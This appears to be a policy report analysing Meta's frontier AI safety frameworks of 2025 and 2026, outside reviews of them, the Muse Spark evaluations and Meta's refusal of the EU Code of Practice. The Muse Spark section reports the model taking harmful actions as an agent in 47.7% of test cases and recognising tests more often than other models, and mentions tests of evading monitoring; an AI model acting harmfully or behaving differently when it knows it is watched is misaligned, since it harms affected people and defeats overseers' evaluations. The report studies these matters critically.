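One possible gap in Meta's framework is the timing of tests. In March 2025, METR found testing timetables in nine of the twelve frameworks but not in Meta's. This was the only one of METR's nine components that Meta's framework lacked. Stein-Perlman had complained on the day of its release that it contained no details on risk assessment. Security may be another gap, since Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

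Careful readers can disagree about such points. In the December 2025 edition of its study, METR reversed its earlier judgment and credited Meta with a timetable for testing, although METR's list shows no revision of Meta's framework in between.

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, written in the week of the release, is kinder to Meta than the Midas Project is. It commends Meta for fulfilling its commitments but criticises the framework for dealing only with misuse. The two verdicts are compatible because the Center for AI Policy was mainly crediting Meta with producing the document, while the Midas Project was judging it against the whole pledge. Meta did publish a framework by February 2025, as it had said it would.

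### How much a published framework proves

Counting published frameworks gives Cohere the same credit as Anthropic. METR warns that listing a document does not mean it endorses the contents, and the contents of the twelve frameworks justify this caution.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for such a young field. Still, a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

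The frameworks are often worded too loosely for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. These scores measure only what the companies have written down, not how careful they are in practice.

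Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, by July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near a danger threshold. All four still counted as having published a framework.

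Even so, the count captures an important difference between Meta and Mistral. Critics could compare Meta's framework with its competitors', find the loopholes and notice if Meta later removed a promise, but they had no Mistral framework to examine. xAI's draft was thin, but it gave the Midas Project a date to hold the company to. Publishing even a weak framework exposes a company to criticism that companies without one largely avoid.

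### The Paris summit

The organisers of the Paris summit did not use it to ask for the missing frameworks, although the pledge had made it the deadline. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks at Seoul. Campos had a professional interest in seeing the frameworks discussed, since he was one of the researchers who scored the twelve that were published.

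The omission fits the rest of the summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a meeting about economic opportunity, with announcements of very large investments and a speech in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, gives its priorities as advancing the public interest and bridging digital divides.

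The United States and Britain declined to sign that statement. The minister Twycross (2025) later explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that the British government felt the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

Opinions differed on the change of direction. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul into requirements, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI Pinky Promises Aren't Enough*. An article on eTrade for all's website instead called the summit a success for moving the debate from safety to innovation and the public good. Someone who accepts that view could still think twenty companies should have had to account for a commitment due at the summit.

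France had some reason to avoid the subject, because Mistral, the only EU company among the signatories, was French and had missed the deadline. Kraus notes that Cédric O, whom he counts among Mistral's co-founders, was a former digital minister and a founding member of President Macron's party. In late 2023 France had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models.

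This doesn't prove that the organisers dropped the follow-up for Mistral's sake. The move away from safety affected much more than the Seoul pledge, and the French government wanted to attract investment, so it had little reason to embarrass the American companies either.

### The response of the two host governments

Britain and South Korea had announced the pledge together, so they had the strongest claim to ask about it. On 3 February 2025, the day Meta published its framework, the British government told Parliament that it would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. The law would build on the Seoul Commitments, according to the statement, republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2025). Such a law could have added a penalty for breaking the pledge, which had none. In August, Kraus reported that the government was still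 delaying its AI legislation.

In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers. She named no company that had missed the deadline and mentioned no penalty (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

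Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that Clark had used the same words five days earlier when asked about Google's compliance. Google had published its framework in May 2024, so the government gave the same general assurance about a company that had met the deadline as about those that had not. The institute may have pressed Mistral privately, but the government gave no public sign of it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has since asked ministers whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient.

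South Korea's public dealings with Mistral have been friendly. In April 2026, senior officials met Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, to discuss cooperation between the government and private companies, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee discusses South Korea France AI cooperation with Mistral*. A vice minister of science met him in Paris on 29 May to discuss the AI industry and talent exchanges, as The Asia Business Daily's *"Europe's OpenAI" Lands in Korea* reports. By June, Mistral was advertising jobs in Seoul.

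## What Meta's safety framework commits Meta to

Meta's framework could constrain the company only if some test result would make Meta hold back a model it wanted to release. The February 2025 version provided for this, but Meta chose the tests, judged the results and could change the rules. In April 2026, Meta removed the instruction to stop development.

### Risk areas and threat scenarios

Meta started from six catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to eight threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to cause one of those outcomes.

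| Area | Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automated break-in, from start to finish, to a company network with best-practice protection | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | Automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | Widespread economic damage from automated long-running scams | 1 |
| Chemical and biological | Known medium-impact weapons within reach of people with low or moderate skill | 2 |
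| Chemical and biological | High-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, for highly skilled groups | 2 |
| Chemical and biological | New kinds of high-impact biological weapon for highly skilled groups | 1 |

An outcome had to meet four criteria to get onto this list. Meta had to be able to trace a path to it and simulate part of that path. The harm also had to be devastating and large-scale, impossible to produce with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up slowly therefore fall outside the framework. Meta also left out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The Center for AI Policy found this omission strange when experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to be a major trend of the year.

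### The test of unique enablement

The most serious finding Meta could make was that a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta defined this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Center for AI Policy complained that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear.

Read literally, this test excludes every model once a competitor has an equally dangerous one. If two companies each built a model that could run a complete attack on a well-defended network, neither model would be unique. Meta's lower threshold has a similar weakness. It depends on uplift, meaning how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it, and Meta lets the comparison group use "existing AI models". Every capable model a rival releases therefore makes Meta's next one look safer. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve published frameworks,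 warn that companies measuring risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

A reasonable argument for Meta's approach is that withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download another that gives dangerous help. The argument is much weaker when the existing model is closed, because its developer can still filter requests and ban users. Meta's definitions do not distinguish between existing models that are open and those that are closed.

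### From test results to a decision

Under the 2025 framework, the assessment of a new model runs roughly as follows:

1. Meta picks a group of comparable models and uses it to decide which tests the new model is likely to need.
2. It tests an early version for the abilities that the threat scenarios require, such as professional-level hacking. If the model lacks them, training continues.
3. If the model has them, Meta tests whether it could carry out a scenario. It may also run uplift studies.
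4. Meta adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and decides on release.

A model that gives no significant uplift is at the moderate level, and Meta may release it. A model that gives significant uplift but cannot carry out a scenario is at the high level. Meta promises not to release such a model and to work on safeguards that would bring it down to moderate. A model that would uniquely enable a scenario, and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate, is at the critical level, and Meta promises to stop developing it.

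Under Meta's framework, a model's risk rating can fall from critical to high without the model becoming any safer. Each threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so after a critical finding Meta first pauses development and looks for other barriers along the path. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and tests the model again, which can lower the rating to high. This is logical, since a terrorist who can design a weapon but cannot make it has no weapon. It also means Meta can respond to a critical finding by revising the framework instead of the model. Development could then continue, but Meta would still have to withhold the model from release.

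Meta has the most discretion over the evidence. It writes that "we do not have a fixed set of evaluations" for every model, and that the science is too weak for "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". These were fair descriptions of the science in 2025. Senior managers approve the final judgement on uplift after consulting experts, including outside ones "where appropriate". As a result, an outsider with the same test results could not work out which risk level Meta should assign.

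Meta promises protection against theft without qualification at the high risk level, but limits that promise to what is "commercially practicable" at the critical level, where theft would do the most damage.

### What would have stopped an open release

The high threshold matters most for an open-weight model because it is the first one that blocks release. Under the 2025 framework, Meta had to keep a model's weights private if it found that the model, even with safeguards, gave significant uplift in any of the eight scenarios. Meta left this decision to "a leadership team", whose members it did not name, and gave no outside body a vote or a veto.

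How often this rule would stop a release depends on which safeguards count. Meta gives four examples: further training, filters against misuse, screening users by location or against sanctions lists, and releasing a model in stages. Of these, only the training is built into the released weights, and users can undo it. In the main text, Meta promises to account for tools an attacker might connect to a model, but it does not mention attackers retraining the model to remove its refusals. An assessor could therefore have tested the model with its refusals intact, rated its risk moderate and complied with the wording, although a careful assessor would have considered such retraining.

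Meta also wrote in the framework that it intended "to continue to openly release models" and that, below the critical risk level, it would weigh benefits as well as risks. The high level is below the critical one, so weighing benefits there is hard to reconcile with a flat rule against releasing high-risk models.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. The release was the first chance to see the framework in use, but Meta does not appear to have published an assessment placing Llama 4 at one of the three levels.

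Meta published a model card, a summary of how a model works and how its developer tested it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of companies' tests, lists "Minimal details" and "No quantitative results" for the cyber-attack testing in Meta's Llama card. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism that Meta's safety report for Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which reproduces part of the card, Meta told developers to do their own safety testing before deploying applications but set no minimum standard.

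None of this violated the framework, because Meta had said only that it planned to keep sharing "relevant information" through documents such as model cards. It had not promised to report on each model or announce the model's risk level.

Meta could also have argued that Llama 4 was outside the framework's scope. The introduction covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the glossary covers only those that exceed them. When Meta later replaced the definition, it quoted the glossary's narrower wording as the definition being replaced. Few reviewers thought Llama 4 was ahead of every other model. There is no public evidence that the framework affected the release, though Meta may have assessed the model thoroughly in private.

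### How outside reviewers scored the first framework

Stelling and colleagues grouped their 65 criteria under four headings and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. The last column of the table shows the score a company would get if it combined all the companies' best practices.

| Heading | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
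| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

These figures come from the March 2026 version, published a month before Meta replaced its framework. Meta's overall score is between Cohere's 8% and Anthropic's 34%. The 54% figure covers only risk treatment, which means safeguards and monitoring whether they work.

METR's comparison is much more favorable to Meta and eventually credited it with all nine components. The two results are compatible because METR recorded only whether each component was present. By that standard, a framework has conditions for halting development if the company describes any, even if only the company can tell when they apply. Stelling and colleagues also looked mainly for the presence of commitments, but they divided them much more finely and gave credit for measurable detail.

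Their study is the better guide to whether a framework constrains a company, though they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Some of the low scores reflect the state of the field more than any failing at Meta. All twelve companies scored poorly on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on an "acceptable level" of risk.

The governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need scientific progress to name the person responsible for a decision or to give someone independent the power to challenge it. But the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic had documented a similar position.

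### What Meta added in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework, is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Meta introduced Muse Spark. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published with the model.

In its safety framework, Meta named two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, to assign risk levels and approve deployments. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year and to give staff a confidential way to report breaches. However, the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the division that builds the models, so the framework makes it clearer who is responsible but provides little independent oversight.

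Meta also added loss of control as a third risk area, focusing on losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it afterwards. Testers first check for warning signs, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or working on a second, conflicting task without doing the main one noticeably worse. A model that shows any of these signs goes on to harder tests, including tests of whether it can evade monitoring.

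Meta made two new promises to publish information. For each frontier release, it will publish a preparedness report with the model's test results, its safeguards and Meta's reasons for deploying it. Meta will also publish a model specification describing how its models should behave, including being honest and accepting being shut down. Later preparedness reports will show how closely each model follows the specification.

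The new definition of a frontier model is harder for Meta to avoid. It includes any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas, even if competitors are ahead. It also includes any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law on safety frameworks. Meta's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B would have been well below Meta's. The capability test will probably matter more as training becomes more efficient. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that it can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

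Meta also partly fixed the comparison with rival models. An outcome now counts as new if people could not achieve it "without access to general-purpose AI", so a competitor's release no longer automatically raises the baseline. But under the definition of an uplift study, the comparison group can still use existing AI models.

### What Meta weakened

The main change is in what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

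| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High: finding | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High: response | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical: finding | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
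| Critical: response | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |

A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in an outcome. This is much easier to show than that the outcome depends on the model alone, so more models should cross the thresholds, but crossing one now has milder consequences.

For the high risk level, the difference between the old and new rules is smaller than the labels suggest. Under both, Meta can release a high-risk model only after reducing the risk to moderate. Meta now records the risk level before it applies safeguards, which is an improvement because the public can see that a model was dangerous without them.

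The change at the critical level is more serious. In 2025, Meta promised to pause development while it investigated, and not to resume until it had identified adequate safeguards. The 2026 table lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it does not define. Elsewhere, Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate, and concedes that the necessary security would be incompatible with active development. Applied strictly, the whole document would still require Meta to halt work for a time. But Meta has removed the explicit promise to pause, which was the easiest part for outsiders to hold it to.

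Meta lists these changes in a log at the end, which is more than many companies do. Stelling and colleagues had argued that outsiders cannot tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise without both a log of changes and the reasons behind them. Meta promises a justification with every update but gives no reason in the log for replacing "Stop". The Seoul pledge also required companies to explain changes of approach. Meta cited that pledge at the start of its 2025 framework but does not mention it in the introduction to the new one.

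### Meta's case for judging outcomes

Meta defended outcome-based thresholds by arguing that a capability alone does not show that a model is dangerous. A model with a doctoral student's knowledge of biology could help to develop vaccines or weapons. In Meta's view, the danger depends on whether the model removes an obstacle that would otherwise stop an attacker. Meta also expected outcome-based thresholds to remain useful for longer than capability-based ones, since the catastrophes people want to prevent change less than the technology does.

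The first argument is sound, but outcomes are much harder to check than capabilities. An outside laboratory can measure whether a model solves a set of hacking problems, but whether a particular attack would have failed without that model depends on the attacker, the target and the other tools available.

The claim about durability has held up less well. The chemical and biological outcomes changed little in fourteen months, but Meta rewrote all three cybersecurity outcomes. The first had been a break-in to a company network with best-practice protection. In the new version, the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, but the target need only have security typical of its kind. For loss of control, Meta gave up listing final harms because many "may not be reasonably foreseeable", and defined the risk by the failure of particular controls.

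The 2026 framework relies on capability tests with numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, for example, testers give a model ten attempts at each of several simple hacking challenges. If it solves at least 75% of them in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high until it has completed more realistic tests. This kind of threshold is easier to verify than anything in the 2025 version.

Meta's other defence is that a company should not remove a model's risks by means that also destroy its value to society. Few people would disagree, and in cybersecurity the ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. But Meta admits that it can't quantify the benefits and that judging them is partly subjective. It gives no rule for how large a benefit would justify a given risk, so the argument could support almost any release. The new framework still discusses benefits but drops the statement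 that Meta will weigh them for every model below the critical level.

### Muse Spark

Muse Spark was a harder test for Meta than Llama 4. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model high for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. The model scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of users' long-term behaviour, and lowered the rating to moderate. It rated the model moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control from the start.

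The 2026 framework gives example limits that a model should meet on certain tests, and the report shows how Muse Spark and three competitors performed on those tests.

| Test | Meta's example limit | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: refusal of dangerous biology requests | At least 80% | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
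| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions as an agent | At most 50% | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

Muse Spark did very well on refusals, but the comparison favours it because Meta tested its own model with the finished product's safeguards and the others through their APIs. Not all the limits are demanding. When attackers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards, the example limit for BioTIER falls to 40%, so a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests and still pass.

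The result on harmful actions is the most troubling. Muse Spark came in just under a limit that Meta published on the day it launched the model, while two competitors recorded no harmful actions. This doesn't prove that Meta chose the limit to fit the model, but a company that sets its own limit when it probably already knows the result has not constrained itself much. The limits for honesty and harmful actions also apply only to models with certain capabilities.

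The report is still far more informative than anything Meta published about Llama 4, and it includes findings unfavourable to Meta. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Meta followed up and found that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which involved dangerous capabilities.

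The report is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch, although Meta's launch-day post referred to it. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigned the same risk levels to a later variant that reasons for longer. Meta rated the risk from Muse Spark 1.1 as high before safeguards and moderate or lower afterwards. The model specification was still internal when Meta tested the first Muse Spark.

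### The open release of October 2026

Meta's assessment of the first Muse Spark did not cover malicious retraining, because users had no access to the weights. For an open release, the 2026 framework requires Meta to consider attackers who can train the model further. Meta must also train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable the model could become.

Muse Spark Open tested this. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 and describes software for training it further. Since the two earlier versions were high-risk before safeguards, version 1.2 probably was too, unless Meta had removed dangerous knowledge from it. If it was high-risk, the case for releasing it depends on whether its built-in safeguards still work after retraining.

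Meta announced that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". By then it called the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It put detailed results in the model card but said only that the full evaluation report would be available "soon". The April framework calls for a report "in a timely manner", so a short delay may comply. But a late report is much less useful for an open model, because Meta cannot recall the weights if readers find a serious mistake in the report.

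Meta has kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. This is the closest Meta has come to withholding weights on safety grounds, but it also had a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. Meta does not appear to have said that a threshold in its framework required the decision.

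## The reasons given for refusing or signing the Code

On 3 February 2025, Meta published a safety framework that it had written itself and was willing to follow. The next day, its new policy chief, Joel Kaplan, told an audience in Brussels that Meta would not sign the EU Code as it then stood. Outside experts were drafting the Code for a regulator to supervise. Kaplan said the draft added rules that went beyond the AI Act and were "frankly, unworkable" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). Eight industry lobby groups had made a similar complaint about overreach a month earlier.

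Companies could still influence the text at that point. About a week later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Financial Times that the Commission would ease some of the Code's tougher reporting requirements, as Fortune (2025) reported. A third draft followed in March and the final Code in July.

### Kaplan's statement of 18 July

Kaplan announced Meta's refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared and fifteen days before the Act's duties began. In the post, which the investment news site TipRanks reproduces, he wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that this over-reach would slow frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on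 it.

He did not name any measure, and he did not repeat the complaint about open-source models that he had made in February. Anyone testing his claims has to work out which parts of the Code he might have meant.

### Legal uncertainty

A signatory arguably could not be sure what it had agreed to. Under the copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". A company must check for itself that its policy satisfies each member state's version of that law. It also promises to obey some machine-readable signals that rightsholders and AI companies have yet to agree on in talks led by the EU.

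The safety chapter also leaves some requirements open-ended. A signatory's tests must be at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that changes as the field advances. When the company looks for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, it must draw on a list of examples ranging from major accidents to concentration of power and "non-human welfare". It must also interpret every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which gives a strict regulator wide discretion.

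The people who drafted the safety chapter shared part of this concern. In their statement of 10 July, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. They also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, so that companies could plan. They made the statement before Kaplan announced Meta's decision.

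Official guidance also came late. Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry complained that detailed guidelines and templates were still missing after the Code appeared, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The Commission published further guidance on the same day as Kaplan's post, according to Kroet's (2025) *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

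A company that refuses to sign still faces uncertainty, because it must show that it complies with the Act without an agreed method for doing so. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied to Meta that such companies "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. He also called the Code "a solid benchmark", according to AI News, so officials would probably compare Meta's methods with it anyway.

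A company that signs the Code publicly accepts a long list of specific promises, and regulators and critics can point to each one it misses. Refusing avoids that risk, and a company with enough lawyers to defend its own methods might prefer to leave open how it must comply. That would be a rational reason for Meta to refuse, but it would mean Meta wanted more room to argue, which is almost the opposite of wanting legal certainty.

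### Measures beyond the AI Act

The safety chapter would have mattered to Meta immediately. AI News puts the training compute of Llama 4, then Meta's newest model, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold for systemic risk. The table compares the Act with the measures that best fit Kaplan's complaint.

| Measure in the Code | Nearest text in the Act | Does the Code go further? |
|---|---|---|
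| Outside evaluators test the model before release, with exceptions | Article 55: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Yes |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Nothing specific | Yes, clearly |
| Technical safeguards against infringing output, and a complaints procedure for rightsholders | Article 53: have a policy for complying with copyright law | Partly |
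| No crawling of known piracy sites; obey signals that reserve rights | Article 53: the same policy must identify and respect such reservations | Slightly |
| Monitoring after release | Article 55: assess risks from the model's use and report serious incidents | Hardly |

Outside evaluation is Kaplan's best example. The Act's wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, does not mention outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Recital 114* comes closest, referring to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. But a recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duty of its own, and this one treats internal testing as acceptable. The Code normally requires outside testing, and a company that finds no qualified evaluator is excused only if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

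Companies had opposed mandatory outside assessment from the beginning. When the first draft appeared, The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the Act did not provide for external audits. The question was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025, according to interface (2025). The Berlin think tank supported strict outside assessment because it protects the integrity of a company's safety process. That is a good argument for the measure, but it doesn't show that the Act requires it. A better legal argument is that Article 55 calls for testing that reflects "the state of the art", which might by now include outside testing.

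The duties after release go even further. The company must publish criteria for choosing independent evaluators and give them free access to the model's most capable version, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model. Evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that has not been trained to refuse requests. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. An open-weight developer meets part of these requirements by publishing the weights, but it would still have to provide the version with the fewest safeguards, which Article 55 does not obviously require.

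The copyright duties are a weaker example. The European Commission's *Article 53* confirms that the Act itself requires every provider to have a copyright policy, and the Code's rules on piracy sites and robots.txt mostly spell out what that policy should contain. The chair of the copyright group also seems to have worried about exceeding the law. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the chair insisted throughout the drafting that the Code could require compliance only with robots.txt, then the only international standard of its kind. The final text also covers other signals, but only if standards bodies have adopted them or they are widely used and generally agreed.

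Article 53 less clearly requires safeguards against infringing output or a complaints procedure, although a policy for obeying copyright law could reasonably include both. The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel (2025) called the third draft of the Code unnecessarily restrictive on copyright but agreed that models should not reproduce protected works or learn from pirated ones.

The last round of drafting tightened some copyright duties and loosened others. The law firm William Fry noted that companies now had to exclude piracy sites, where an earlier draft had asked only for reasonable efforts to avoid them. The drafters also dropped a proposed duty to check the source of copyrighted data bought from others. They made a small concession to developers of open models, who can warn users against infringing uses in the documentation instead of prohibiting those uses in the licence.

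Monitoring has a much firmer basis in the Act. A provider can hardly assess the risks of a model's use, or report serious incidents, without following what happens after release, and Recital 114 mentions "post-market monitoring". The Code lets the company choose its methods, and its examples include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. Meta could do all of this for downloaded copies of Llama, even though it could not log what people did with them. Most of the burden on open developers comes from the Act rather than the Code.

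The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the official description of the Code as helping companies meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones". That is hard to believe of the duty to give evaluators a model with the fewest safeguards. A more convincing defence is that signing is voluntary, and that a detailed method for complying with a short law will always include things the law leaves out. The safety chapter also recognises that companies may find other methods with equal or better results. Lawyers at William Fry nevertheless called the copyright section quasi-regulatory.

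Kaplan was right that parts of the Code go beyond the Act, although "far beyond" is an exaggeration for most of them. This does not explain why Meta refused the whole document. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that by 18 July the Commission had confirmed that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Meta could have rejected the safety and copyright chapters and signed the transparency chapter, which contains none of these measures. xAI later signed a single chapter.

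### Harm to European companies

Kaplan's third reason was that European firms would lose products they could have built on if the Code led developers to delay their models in Europe or keep them out. The loss could be greater with an open-weight model, which those firms could have run and adapted themselves.

Google shared Meta's concern but still chose to sign the Code. Its announcement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, warns that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". Refusing the Code does little for the European firms Kaplan had in mind, since the AI Act applies to Meta's models either way.

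As evidence, Kaplan wrote that 44 of Europe's largest businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, had called in a letter for the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The names listed there include Airbus, BNP Paribas and Siemens Energy, but not Bosch, SAP or Siemens itself.

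The executives published their letter on 3 July, a week before the final Code, so they cannot have been objecting to its final measures. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They also objected that the duties for general-purpose models would begin in August while the "much anticipated Code of Practice has yet to be released". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, also signed the letter.

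### Mistral's path from delay to signature

Mistral had resisted this part of the law from early on. In late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, Mensch argued publicly that the EU should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. In line with this, Mistral joined Airbus and ASML in the July 2025 letter calling for a delay to the AI Act (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025). In June the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready. After the letter, however, it was not open to a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

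By 18 July, fifteen days after the letter, Mistral had said it would sign the Code. This was partly consistent with the letter, whose specific complaint about general-purpose models was that companies would have to comply before they had seen the Code, which they now had. Mistral also needed a way to comply, because the duties started on 2 August and no delay was in prospect. The Code was the only way the Commission had prepared.

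Mistral does not appear to have given a public reason for signing, but other companies did. OpenAI spoke of "continuity, reliability, and trust", and Anthropic said the Code advanced principles it had long supported, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

*European AI: A playbook to own it*, a list of 22 proposals that Mistral AI published in 2026, also does not explain why the company signed the Code. Parts of it resemble Kaplan's arguments. Mistral warns that complex digital rules could stifle investment and innovation in Europe, and it wants the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and six other digital laws. It asks for clearer documentation requirements and a definition of the thresholds for systemic risk. It also proposes that new rules apply only once their standards and guidelines exist. The 2025 letter had mentioned unfinished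 guidelines and standards only as a reason for the two-year pause it proposed.

Mistral went further on copyright than Kaplan's statement did. It proposed that every commercial provider of AI models in Europe pay a levy on its revenue into a fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, providers would be "shielded from liability for training on materials accessible on the web". The proposal implies that Mistral was not content with existing copyright law.

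Kaplan objected to additions to the AI Act, but Mistral proposed one that would fall mainly on large companies. Under its proposal, AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million would have to submit independently verified environmental assessments before they could win public contracts, and include the results in their technical documentation under Article 53.

The lobbying continued after that. In May 2026 the heads of seven European technology companies published a joint article in several newspapers calling for a simpler AI Act, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels*. Mistral's head was among them, even though the company had signed the Code. SAP and Siemens, which Kaplan had cited a year earlier, also joined the appeal.

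### Meta's alleged motives

Some commentators suspected that Meta's real objection was to the copyright chapter. InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU's AI Code of Practice* cites Engadget's observation that the Code bans training on pirated material, and adds that Meta's use of pirated books is well documented. The writer had a personal interest, since several of the books were his. In the week of Kaplan's post, Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer in several copyright cases against AI companies, showed internal Meta messages to a congressional hearing. According to Music Business Worldwide, the messages indicated that staff knew they were training models on illegally obtained content.

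Meta's legal exposure is documented, but linking it to the refusal is an inference, and not a very strong one. The Code's rule on piracy sites governs how a signatory collects web data in future. Signing would not have required Meta to admit anything about the past, and refusing gave it no protection from lawsuits. Anthropic supported the Code soon after a California court ordered it to stand trial over books from pirate libraries. Meta could also have rejected only the copyright chapter and signed the rest.

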